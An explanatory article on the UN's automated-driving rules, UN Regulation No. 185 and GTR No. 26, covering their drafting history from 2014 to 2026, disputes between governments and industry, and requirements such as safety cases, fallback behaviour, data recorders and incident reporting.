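# The UN rules on automated driving systems: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

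## Two treaties and ten years of preparation, 2014 to early 2024

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 are parallel sets of safety rules for self-driving vehicles. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted both in June 2026. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The vote established the GTR, but the UN Regulation is still a draft. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text, which gave them six months to object.

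WP.29 meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but countries outside Europe, including Japan, Nigeria and New Zealand, have also joined its treaties. Six working parties prepare its texts. GRVA, the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles, is in charge of self-driving vehicles. It dates from June 2018, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

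### Selling the same car under two systems

WP.29 needed two texts because countries enforce vehicle safety rules in two ways, each with its own treaty. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations*, a page on a site that republishes the forum's papers, traces the 1958 Agreement to an effort to ease trade in vehicle equipment within Europe. The 1998 Agreement was created for countries that do not use type approval.

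A manufacturer that wants to sell a model in Germany must first get type approval. An approval authority checks the model, often through a designated test organisation, and declares that it meets the UN Regulation in question. The manufacturer must also certify that every car it builds is identical to the approved one. Under the 1958 Agreement, in the revised text published by the United Nations (2016), every other country that applies the same UN Regulation must accept the approval without further tests or paperwork. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that each car meets the federal safety standards, without applying for approval, and the authorities may check cars once they are on the market.

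This difference matters more for driving software than for a seat belt. Much of the evidence that the software is safe is in the manufacturer's own files, and only the type-approval system requires an authority to examine it before the first sale.

A UN Regulation comes with an approval procedure and binds the countries that apply it, though any party may decline a particular regulation. A GTR contains requirements and test methods but no mutual recognition. It takes legal effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law, so the resulting law can differ between countries. Under the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), a party that votes for a GTR must put it through its national rulemaking process, but may still decide not to adopt it if it explains why in writing.

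The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both treaties. Canada, China and the United States belong only to the 1998 Agreement, which led to much of the later dispute over who should draft what. Australia is a party to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that its delegate raised this in GRVA.

### The vocabulary

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain is the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the ADS, such as certain roads, weather or hours of the day. These definitions follow the European Commission's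 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an EU law that dealt with the same subject earlier and on a smaller scale.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, and systems at Level 3 and above count as ADS. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its domain, but a person in the vehicle, called the fallback user, must take over on request. A Level 4 system is also limited to its domain but needs no fallback user, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system has no limits on where and when it can drive.

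A few more terms recur in the drafting disputes. A safety management system is the set of audited processes by which a manufacturer manages the safety of its ADS from design to retirement. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. In-service monitoring and reporting is the manufacturer's duty to watch the ADS in use and tell the authorities about safety-relevant occurrences. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is the on-board recorder, a kind of black box.

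### From a discussion group to a framework

Work on the subject began in 2014, more than eleven years before the rules appeared. It started in an informal group on intelligent transport systems (electronics and communications in road traffic) that Japan and the United Kingdom chaired. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to revise the Terms of Reference for the Intelligent Transport Systems* describes a plan to turn the group towards automated driving, rename it accordingly and work towards harmonised requirements "where product regulation is warranted". In November 2014 WP.29 endorsed draft terms of reference so that the group could start at once, and its chair spoke of the need for flexible and swift action. The group's first task was to define the levels of automation.

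In 2018 WP.29 adopted definitions of automated driving and general principles for a future regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the Definitions of Automated Driving under WP.29* (2018) records that WP.29 amended the text so that regulators could treat the principles as guidelines. The newly founded GRVA then discussed an overall plan. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Informal Working Group on Functional Requirements for Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), its members differed slightly over what they wanted. Some wanted a compilation of existing national guidelines, while others wanted a document that would also direct the work.

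In June 2019, WP.29 adopted a framework document that set out key safety principles for vehicles of Level 3 and higher and listed priorities with deliverables and timelines, according to CLEPA's *UNECE*, a notice from the European association of automotive suppliers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019) shows that Japan introduced the final amendments on behalf of China, the EU, the United States and itself, so the plan had sponsors from both treaties. New informal groups followed on functional requirements, validation methods, data recorders, and cybersecurity together with software updates.

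### A first regulation, for motorway lanes

Meanwhile, WP.29 finished a much narrower rule, UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving within a motorway lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), the original proposal allowed this on highways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant in traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 42 parties voted for it in June 2020, none voted against and one abstained.

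The system could be used only under the conditions listed in Mondaq's *UN Regulation on Level 3 Lane Keeping System*: a driver in the driver's seat, belted and available to take over; no system failure; a working DSSAD; and a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. WP.29 later amended the regulation to cover trucks, buses and coaches, as Prime Mover reported in *UN adopts first binding regulation for level 3 autonomous trucks*. Another amendment, adopted in June 2022, raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

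These changes did not remove the need for a driver. Authorities could not use Regulation No. 157 to approve a taxi with an empty front seat or a private car that drives itself through a town. According to the United Nations treaty register, 57 parties apply the regulation, but Canada, China and the United States do not.

### What an ADS must do, and how to check it

Two of the new groups took on the more general work. Functional Requirements for Automated Vehicles (FRAV) was to define what an ADS must do, and Validation Methods for Automated Driving (VMAD) was to work out how to assess it. Chen, from China, led FRAV with colleagues from the United States and Germany, while Canada and the Netherlands chaired VMAD. *IWG on FRAV* (Chen, 2021) presented the lane-keeping rules as an application of the two groups' methods to one situation. Both groups worked without deciding which treaty their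 results would serve.

VMAD produced the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM), with a master document in 2021 and guidelines in 2023. NATM combines several kinds of evidence because no single test can cover everything an ADS may encounter on the road. The GTR kept this approach and combines virtual, track and real-world testing.

FRAV had a harder time. It brought draft guidelines to WP.29 in March 2022 and got mixed reactions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). The European Commission fully supported the guidelines and said it had already drawn on the concepts for EU legislation. The US delegate thought the text was too immature to issue as an official document. The section on how people and the ADS interact delayed FRAV the most. GRVA noted a temporary lack of consensus on it in 2023, and FRAV did not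 deliver it until November of that year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidelines for Regulatory Requirements and Verifiable Criteria for ADS Safety Validation* (2023).

By then a joint integration group was combining the requirements and assessment methods into one set of non-binding guidelines. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS safety* (2023) lists a June 2023 proposal for the structure of common recommendations, and the group expected to finish the integrated guidelines by June 2024.

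### The EU goes first

The EU had binding rules well before that. Regulation 2022/1426, of August 2022, lets authorities grant type approval to the ADS of fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them on a fixed route between two points, and parking themselves in a predefined facility. The first two cover robotaxis, shuttles and freight runs.

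Much of the EU law's content reappears in the UN texts. The European Commission reasoned that an ADS is too complex for performance tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management system, its choice of traffic scenarios (ordinary, critical and failure cases) and the credibility of its simulations. The manufacturer must also report data from use on the road. The law defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

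Its scope still left a large gap. The law lets a vehicle with both a manual and an automated mode switch between them only at a standstill, so it does not cover a car that hands control back while moving. Regulation No. 157 allowed that handover, but only for motorway lane keeping, so neither covered a privately owned car with a more general ADS. Member States also kept the right to decide where and how fully automated vehicles could operate in traffic.

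### One group, two texts

In January 2023 CLEPA and OICA, the international association of carmakers, asked GRVA to set up a task force to plan how to turn the guidelines into law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2023) records OICA's argument that no government had committed to a regulation and that these vehicles could not be on the road without one. The VMAD co-chairs were unconvinced. The Dutch co-chair feared a distraction and expected delays from industry's own lack of input, while the Canadian co-chair preferred to stay neutral between the two treaties. GRVA thought the texts were not yet mature enough for regulation.

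Eight months later the European Commission and the United Kingdom proposed their own task force to draft a UN Regulation, which would fall under the 1958 Agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new Task Force on Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reproduces the debate in GRVA, which was mainly about who would be left out. The US delegation urged GRVA to avoid any process that would exclude Canada, China and the United States. It announced that it would sponsor a GTR and warned of fragmentation if two groups wrote ADS requirements in parallel. Canada wanted to continue with the FRAV and VMAD format, independent of the 1958 Agreement. China also favoured a global approach and proposed developing both a UN Regulation and a GTR. Japan sided with the Commission and the United Kingdom, but its delegate, who chaired the executive committee of the 1998 Agreement, pointed out that a GTR was a matter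 for that committee and offered to raise it there in November.

The Commission denied wanting to exclude anyone. It replied that it had heard of no concrete risk in starting under the 1958 Agreement, and that holding back the countries of that treaty was also a form of exclusion. Both positions had merit, because countries that rely on type approval could not recognise each other's ADS approvals without a UN Regulation, and the United States had little reason to invest in a text it could not apply.

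The compromise, document WP.29-191-30, came in November 2023 after several meetings of WP.29's coordinating committee. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory approach for Automated Driving Systems* (2023) presents the document and the debate on it. Under the compromise, a single informal group would develop a GTR and a UN Regulation together by 2026, building on the work of FRAV and VMAD. GRVA would also hold at least two workshops a year. The single group addressed the American objection to parallel drafting, and the end date partly addressed the Commission's complaint about delay. The United Kingdom, with EU support, also asked for a timeline for the group to report against. Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and both industry associations supported the revised document. Only the International Telecommunication Union expressed caution. It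 wanted the rules to treat vehicles that still have a driver separately from those built only for automated driving, such as shuttles.

The formal proposal for the ADS working group followed on 26 January 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for an informal working group on Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the group's task as drafting both texts. When WP.29 met in March, Canada offered to host the first leadership meeting in Ottawa that same month and called on industry to help, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Vehicle automation* (2023). China pointed to its leadership in FRAV and promised to promote the new group's work, Japan hoped the schedule would hold, and the United States said it appreciated the global cooperation. These four countries would lead the group together with the European Commission and the United Kingdom.

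The same six parties asked the executive committee of the 1998 Agreement for authority to develop the GTR, and the committee endorsed the request. Australia asked whether this would create a second working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the secretariat answered that "one unique" group and the GRVA workshops would cover all regulatory work on ADS.

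## Drafting and disputes, March 2024 to May 2026

The ADS working group first met in April 2024 and had until June 2026 to finish both texts. Each of the six parties that had proposed the GTR supplied a co-chair. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the secretaries came from the American Automotive Policy Council (which speaks for US carmakers), JASIC (a Japanese centre for vehicle standards), OICA and SAE International. Some of these bodies both helped to run the process and pressed for changes, but only the contracting parties could vote on the result.

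The group wrote the safety requirements, and GRVA's workshops drafted the additional text needed under each treaty, such as approval procedures and approval marks for the UN Regulation and a statement of rationale for the GTR. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands and Australia acted as "ambassadors" and kept the group and the workshops informed of each other's progress. Over two years the group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings.

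Companies and associations contributed papers from the start. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a dated list of documents, has 190 entries for 2024. In May 2024, CLEPA and OICA set out their basic principles for an ADS regulation. In October, the robotaxi company Waymo gave the group a presentation on safety cases, and China presented its approach to the GTR at a workshop in Beijing.

### From common provisions to two drafts

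The group began with the provisions that the two texts would share and had a consolidated draft of them by 5 February 2025. It then reworked the draft extensively, and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists 278 documents for 2025. The United Kingdom submitted a new version at the end of March. In May members had tables of comments on more than a dozen parts of the text, from the definitions to the audit of safety management systems. The July session in Finland was meant to add the requirements for the on-board recorder and the administrative provisions from the workshops.

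In the autumn the group split the common text into a draft GTR and a draft UN Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) dates the formal proposal for the GTR, GRVA/2026/2, to 10 November 2025. The proposal for the UN Regulation, GRVA/2026/3, has the same date. Neither proposal was final, and members submitted more than two dozen further papers for a December session in Tokyo.

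GRVA adopted both drafts, with amendments, at its session of 19 to 23 January 2026 and sent them on for a vote in June. It still had to finalise the provisions on data collection, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. When WP.29 looked at the drafts in March, they still contained square brackets, which mark undecided wording. At that meeting, the Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. Separate expert groups had meanwhile checked whether older vehicle regulations suited vehicles with an ADS, and they reported 93 proposed amendments.

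### Disputes among governments and with industry

The group's later papers show no split between the EU, the United States, China and Japan comparable to the 2023 quarrel over who should draft the rules. Governments disagreed mostly over wording and detail. China submitted nine papers between 18 and 25 June 2025, on matters such as the meaning of "activation" and what an ADS should do after a collision. Japan commented in September on the terms "safety concept" and "useful life". GlobalAutoRegs lists no paper from the US government alone between February and December 2025. CLEPA and OICA often wrote together, so the industry's wishes are easier to trace. The GlobalAutoRegs list gives titles, dates and often proposers, but seldom reasons or outcomes.

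Governments and industry both submitted proposals on confirmatory testing, in which an authority runs tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. The United Kingdom submitted a paper in April 2025 on how an assessment proceeds and the tests it includes. It then proposed a clarification for the October session in Vancouver, where China proposed amendments. China followed up with a paper of options on 16 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the question was probably still open then. SAE International asked for another clarification in December. The record does not show how much of each proposal the group accepted.

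The draft GTR of January 2026 left the decision to governments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, quoted it as allowing such tests "at the option of the Contracting Party". The Alliance complained that the draft did not define the test scenarios precisely and that authorities might repeat tests the manufacturer had already done, and suggested that they audit the manufacturer's testing instead. The Commission's proposed guidance of April 2026 gave the industry only part of what it wanted. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission tied the scenarios to the ADS feature, its operational design domain and the safety case. But it also allowed tests at the edge of the domain or outside it, presumably to see whether the ADS copes with its limits.

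#### Recognition of approvals

The 1958 Agreement's rule of mutual recognition is harder to accept for an ADS than for a headlamp, because the approving authority has to judge a safety case instead of just reading a test result. If one country's authority is lenient, the other countries still have to accept the cars it approves.

In October 2024 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on mutual recognition, information sharing and peer review, which suggests that it wanted authorities to be able to review each other's work. OICA presented its own concept for mutual recognition on 30 October 2025. The same day, CLEPA and OICA proposed changes to the draft administrative provisions, and the United Kingdom submitted a version of those provisions. On 28 November the United Kingdom submitted an amendment to the text on recognition. GlobalAutoRegs lists these papers but not the group's decisions on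 them.

In January 2026, Switzerland asked GRVA whether paragraph 17 of the draft UN Regulation, on the competencies of approval authorities, also applied to "receiving" authorities, those of countries that must accept an approval granted elsewhere. The United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the "granting" authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On that reading, paragraph 17 gives a receiving country no ground to assess the same ADS again, which fits the general rule of the treaty. The reply did not amend the draft. In the spring, the working group added a review of the recognition provisions to its list of future work.

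#### Handing over to driver assistance

On 3 December 2025 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting an ADS that reaches its limits fall back to assisted driving. Driver assistance can steer and brake, but the person at the wheel remains responsible for the driving. The switch could avoid an unnecessary stop on a motorway, but a person who has just been reading might be unsure how much of the driving they now have to do.

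GlobalAutoRegs does not record how the group dealt with the proposal or who opposed it. It reports that by May 2026 the group had listed transitions from an ADS to driver assistance among the existing items that needed amendment or improvement. On a related point, the group's experts had not fully explored how fallback to a stopped state should differ between ADS features with a fallback user and those without one. They recommended leaving an explanation out of the guidance document rather than speculating.

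#### Remote termination

In December 2025, SAE International and Australia both asked for clearer provisions on remote termination, which means ending automated driving from a distance. SAE submitted its paper on 4 December, and Australia's reached its third revision on 22 December. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a later proposal whose submitter counted 19 references to remote functions in the UN Regulation and found that only remote termination was defined.

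A robotaxi company may have staff who watch vehicles from a control room, advise them or intervene, but the regulation does not define the difference between these activities. The group left remote assistance for a later version. British guidance proposed in April 2026 nevertheless allowed manufacturers to use remote intervention when a police officer or another road safety agent gives the vehicle instructions.

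#### Confidential reports and simulation data

On 3 December 2025 the industry associations CLEPA and OICA asked for clearer provisions on the confidentiality of in-service reports. There is no record of what became of this request. A few months later, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised similar concerns in the United States. It said that safety cases, reports and audit files together give a detailed picture of how a company develops its technology, and that reviewers who see one manufacturer's file may use what they learned when they judge a competitor's. It was also concerned that the opposing side in US lawsuits could demand the documents. The Alliance therefore wanted authorities to request only what an assessment requires and to sign confidentiality agreements.

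OICA's second request, also from 3 December, was to clarify the rules on keeping data from the validation of simulations. The Alliance counted storing simulation data among the main costs of complying. The group agreed to the content of OICA's paper but failed to put it into the drafts. GRVA's experts noticed the omission in May 2026, a month before the vote, and revised the documents.

### The consultation in the United States

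At GRVA's January session the US delegate said that her country was proud of the work and would publish the draft GTR for comment. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) followed on 23 January, with a comment period of 30 days. The agency asked about four things:

- whether the requirements and tests were technically feasible and brought safety or other benefits;
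- whether they conflicted with the existing federal safety standards;
- how adopting the GTR might affect the development and use of ADS technology in the United States;
- what technical, scientific or economic data supported or challenged the requirements.

The notice said GRVA was expected to endorse the text in the spring, but GRVA approved it that same week. In May the working group reported that it had accepted only three proposals since January, all for minor amendments. Commenters thus had a better chance of influencing the American vote, and any later American law, than of changing the text.

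The Alliance for Automotive Innovation urged the United States to vote for the GTR, but most of its 22-page submission consisted of objections. A vote for a GTR does not oblige a country to adopt it, so carmakers could support a common text that might open foreign markets and still contest its details in Washington.

Their main legal argument was that self-certification only works if safety standards are objective and measurable, as US law requires. The draft required an ADS to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance pointed out that nobody had defined this driver in measurable terms, and it quoted NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for such standards did not yet exist. It preferred the draft's more general principle, the absence of unreasonable risk. But that principle has no numerical threshold either, so the change would have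 made the standard more flexible but no easier to measure.

The Alliance also objected to the rule that the ADS "shall not cause collisions". It argued that no driving system can rule out every collision, because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. SAE International proposed guidance to make the rule easier to apply. Under its proposal, a manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of any collision during its real-world tests or confirmatory tests. If the ADS had helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. Collisions after the vehicle went on sale would fall under in-service monitoring and the law of the country concerned.

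Another of the Alliance's objections arose from the difference between the two treaties. It called an authority's review of the safety case before deployment "fundamentally a type-approval mechanism" and said NHTSA had neither the legal power nor the staff for it. It proposed that NHTSA handle safety cases through a separate regulation on documents and audits, outside the vehicle standards, and concentrate on oversight after deployment. It also criticized the reporting thresholds, writing that if "medical attention" made an incident reportable, this could cover someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. On costs, it pointed to the statement in the GTR's preamble that quantitative data were lacking.

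AAMVA, the association of the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, wanted much of what the Alliance opposed (AAMVA 2026). In its comment of 3 February, it supported the draft and asked NHTSA to require advance approval of safety cases, with review by independent third parties and public summaries. The Alliance doubted that independent review suited the American system and asked that manufacturers at least be allowed to use their own staff from a separate part of the company. AAMVA wanted the public to see disengagement rates (how often automated driving ends and a person takes over), near misses and traffic violations. It also proposed an international database of incidents and an official record of each vehicle's SAE level for police to look up.

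AAMVA and the Alliance also disagreed about traffic law. AAMVA said the GTR must explicitly require vehicles to obey all traffic laws where they drive. The Alliance accepted this as a design goal but not as a federal standard, because states and towns write their own traffic laws, many of which call for judgement. It saw no practical way to regulate a different software version for every jurisdiction. AAMVA's members have to deal with vehicles that break local law, but an explicit requirement would make carmakers certify compliance with thousands of local rules. The GTR cannot settle who should carry that burden in the United States.

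AAMVA and the Alliance both wanted some reciprocity between countries, which the GTR could not provide. AAMVA wanted countries to recognise each other's findings on ADS performance. The Alliance hoped for some reciprocity between the countries of the two treaties, and suggested that NHTSA could provide a basis for it by assessing vehicles under voluntary standards or its New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for safety.

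The law firm Sidley viewed the missing thresholds more favourably. It wrote in March 2026 that the lack of a single bright-line performance metric gives each country flexibility to fit the GTR into its own legal system. China was already using that flexibility, having told GRVA in January that its national regulation would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

### Animals and the last corrections

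GRVA met once more before the vote, from 18 to 22 May 2026. Sentient Futures, a non-profit that works on how AI affects animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user" in paragraph 2.21. GRVA's experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving. One of the draft's annexes lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts warned that the definition was critical and asked whether including animals would mean an ADS had to respond to insects.

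The objection is more to the breadth of the word "animals" than to the idea behind the proposal, and limiting the definition to animals above a certain size would largely resolve it. A list of behaviours to consider also differs from the definition, because changing the definition could affect every requirement that mentions other road users. The experts postponed the question to the working group's July session in Brussels, so the texts went to the vote with the definition unchanged.

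Most of the other corrections in May were small. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one paragraph of the draft GTR still used the term "approval authority", from the type-approval system, and the working group proposed replacing it with "assessment". Another correction changed "a" to "the" in a provision on whether a user is looking at the area relevant to the driving task. Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Transport Safety Council had proposed this change along with guidance that divides the area into zones such as the windscreen, mirrors and instrument display. GlobalAutoRegs dates the last set of amendments to the UN Regulation to 20 May. GRVA adopted the amendments to both texts and asked the secretariat to submit them for the June vote.

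## What the adopted rules require

Both texts apply to systems at SAE Level 3 and above, from cars that may still ask the user to take over to driverless taxis. The UN Regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheeler, L6 and L7, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The GTR covers categories 1 and 2, the 1998 Agreement's classes for passenger and goods vehicles. In March 2026, the motorcycle makers' association IMMA told WP.29 that its members did not yet build automated L6 or L7 vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

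### The safety standard

An ADS must pose no unreasonable risk to safety, and it must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving reported both requirements from the January draft. After the vote, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), a Canadian law firm's briefing, still quoted the comparison with a human driver.

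The standard of a competent and careful driver is higher than that of an average driver. Crash statistics for the whole population include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so an ADS could beat the average and still fall short. In July 2026 the working group discussed how the Guidance and Interpretation Document, which explains the rules without adding duties, should handle this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, taking national circumstances into account. Two manufacturers could therefore measure their systems against different drivers on the same road. Manufacturers may compare the ADS with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly or combine approaches, and no approach counts as better than another. If they use data on real drivers, they should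 select and interpret it appropriately.

### Driving in normal, critical and failure situations

In ordinary traffic, the ADS must detect and respond to anything relevant to the driving task and follow local traffic rules. It must also react properly to priority vehicles such as ambulances and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. In a critical situation, such as another car cutting in sharply, it must not cause a collision. If it cannot avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity", in the words of the draft Sidley quoted. The draft also required the vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that in parts of the United States it may take a long time for anyone to arrive.

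Failures of the ADS itself are harder to cover with a general rule because they depend on the design, so the manufacturer must describe how each ADS feature responds to them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the last amendments before the vote listed the possible responses: fallback, redundancy (spare components), diversity (different kinds of systems for the same job) and removal of automated driving functions. Sandhu and colleagues explain that the ADS must also support remote termination and then stay off until it is authorised again.

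### A takeover request that nobody answers

The rules divide ADS features into two types: ADSF-1, which needs a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which does not. Each feature is classified separately, so one car could have an ADSF-1 for motorways and an ADSF-2 that parks it.

While driving on a motorway, an ADSF-1 checks that the fallback user is available in case conditions such as heavy rain exceed the limits of its operational design domain. The draft defined "available" as "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation took this to mean not sleeping, not reclined and not too far from the controls, but wanted this stated explicitly in the text.

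The ADS now prompts the user to take over and begins a "system-initiated deactivation". According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, to avoid confusion about who is driving. One sign of readiness is that the user is looking at the area relevant to the driving task. Contact with the steering wheel seems to be another, since several governments later proposed replacing that sign with being in a position to operate the controls.

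In this example the user does not react. The ADS must then bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, as AUTOCRYPT explains. The rules do not prescribe how or where the vehicle should do this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the vehicle is expected to stop fully with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space. These options differ greatly in risk, and a car stopped in a motorway lane at night may satisfy the definition and still be in serious danger from the traffic behind.

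An annex gives a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in connection with fallback, one of the few numbers in this area. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group removed the brackets around it in May. A car braking steadily at that rate from 100 km/h would stop in about 7 seconds and 96 metres.

The wording on unanswered requests is less clear than AUTOCRYPT's account suggests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stating explicitly that an ADSF-1 must fall back if the handover cannot be completed or there is not enough time for it. They also wanted warnings to grow stronger while the user fails to respond.

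### How the manufacturer shows that the ADS is safe

The safety management system must undergo periodic internal and external audits, according to Sidley. The company needs a safety policy that sets out its principles, recognises the risks of its work on ADS and describes its organisation and safety culture. The system also includes training plans and channels for safety information. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supported combining such a system with a safety case for each feature, reasoning that software updates and larger operating areas can make earlier safety claims out of date.

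These duties extend to suppliers, so a carmaker that buys sensors or driving software has to manage the related safety requirements along the supply chain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that carmakers often know little about their suppliers' suppliers, and that some of them are outside the authority's jurisdiction. It also considered much of the system redundant, since many manufacturers already follow international standards on functional safety, cybersecurity and risk management.

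#### Tests and simulations

Evidence about the ADS comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can cover many situations, including ones too dangerous to stage. On a track, engineers can repeat a manoeuvre with a real vehicle under controlled conditions. Public roads expose the ADS to situations that nobody thought to program.

A simulation is useful as evidence only if its results resemble what would happen on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain (the linked programs that model the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic). For example, a toolchain may reproduce camera images well in daylight but badly in fog. The manufacturer would then need other evidence of how the system performs in fog.

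The draft also required documentation of the qualifications of individuals who work with the toolchain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considered this far too prescriptive and wanted authorities to judge the credibility of the results instead. Good credentials do not guarantee a good model, but authorities have few real results to compare with simulations of crashes that are too rare or dangerous to reproduce. They therefore have to rely partly on how the team built and checked the model.

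#### The safety case

The safety case brings the evidence together. In the draft, it had three parts: a description of the system, the safety concept and the argument that the ADS is safe. The description includes the operational design domain, with its geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic.

The argument consists of claims and the evidence for them. A robotaxi company might claim that its vehicles stop in time for pedestrians who step out from between parked cars at night. It would support the claim with simulations of many such encounters, track tests with dummies, and records from night driving. It would also have to explain why these results hold for the streets where it wants to operate, and why any remaining risk is acceptable.

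The draft also called for an independent review of the safety case. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft did not specify the reviewer's qualifications, whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company, or who would be responsible if the reviewer missed a defect.

### What the authority assesses

The authority audits the safety management system, assesses the test environments and examines the safety case. It may ask for demonstrations or further tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the last amendments before the vote clarified that the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply when such tests are conducted or required. The Alliance noted that the draft gave no timetable for the review, no procedure for resolving disagreements and no right of appeal. The draft also did not specify how often audits should take place.

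The two texts differ most at this stage. Under the UN Regulation, the assessment leads to a type approval, while under the GTR each country decides how to fit the assessment into its own system.

The requirements for driving and for manufacturers in the GTR and the UN Regulation largely correspond, but the paragraph numbers differ by two. The driving rules are in section 4 of the GTR and section 6 of the UN Regulation, and the recorder rules are in Annex 6 of the GTR and Annex 8 of the UN Regulation. The drafters mixed up some of these numbers in the GTR and have proposed corrections. The problems with the assessment provisions are more serious. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group still has drafting issues to settle, and the United Kingdom found that some requirements in the UN Regulation had no specific assessment provision and that some assessment provisions had no corresponding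 requirement.

### From a collision to the annual report

If an approved robotaxi hits a cyclist who then needs hospital treatment, the DSSAD must keep visual images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it. The May amendments included this interval, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it as mandatory among the final changes to the GTR. At a steady 50 km/h, the robotaxi would cover about 97 metres in the 7 seconds before the impact, so the images should help to show when the cyclist came into view.

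Investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface in a standard format. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and supply the information needed to interpret it, according to Sidley. The draft gave access to "authorized entities". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft did not define these entities or the legal process for obtaining data. The Alliance also objected to making some data, including locations, available through the vehicle's infotainment system.

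The manufacturer then has to decide whether the collision is serious enough to report quickly. The draft's thresholds included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck, and the cyclist's injury clearly meets the first. As the Alliance pointed out, needing a tow truck is a less reliable sign of severity, because a minor knock can damage a sensor and leave an automated vehicle unable to drive.

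There are three stages of reporting:

| Stage | What the manufacturer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First report | The critical event | Promptly |
| Follow-up | Further information, where required | Within 30 days |
| Periodic report | Data on safety performance | Every year |

Sandhu and colleagues give the deadlines but don't specify a number of hours or days for the first report. Consumer Reports described the same sequence in the January draft, starting with "timely" notification. Manufacturers must report collisions, operation outside the design domain, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications.

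Consumer Reports wanted any American version to include the distance driven with the ADS engaged. Without that figure, ten collisions in a million kilometres would look the same as ten in a hundred million. The organization also asked for reports to show whether remote assistance was in use, which could reveal how much the ADS depends on people in a control room.

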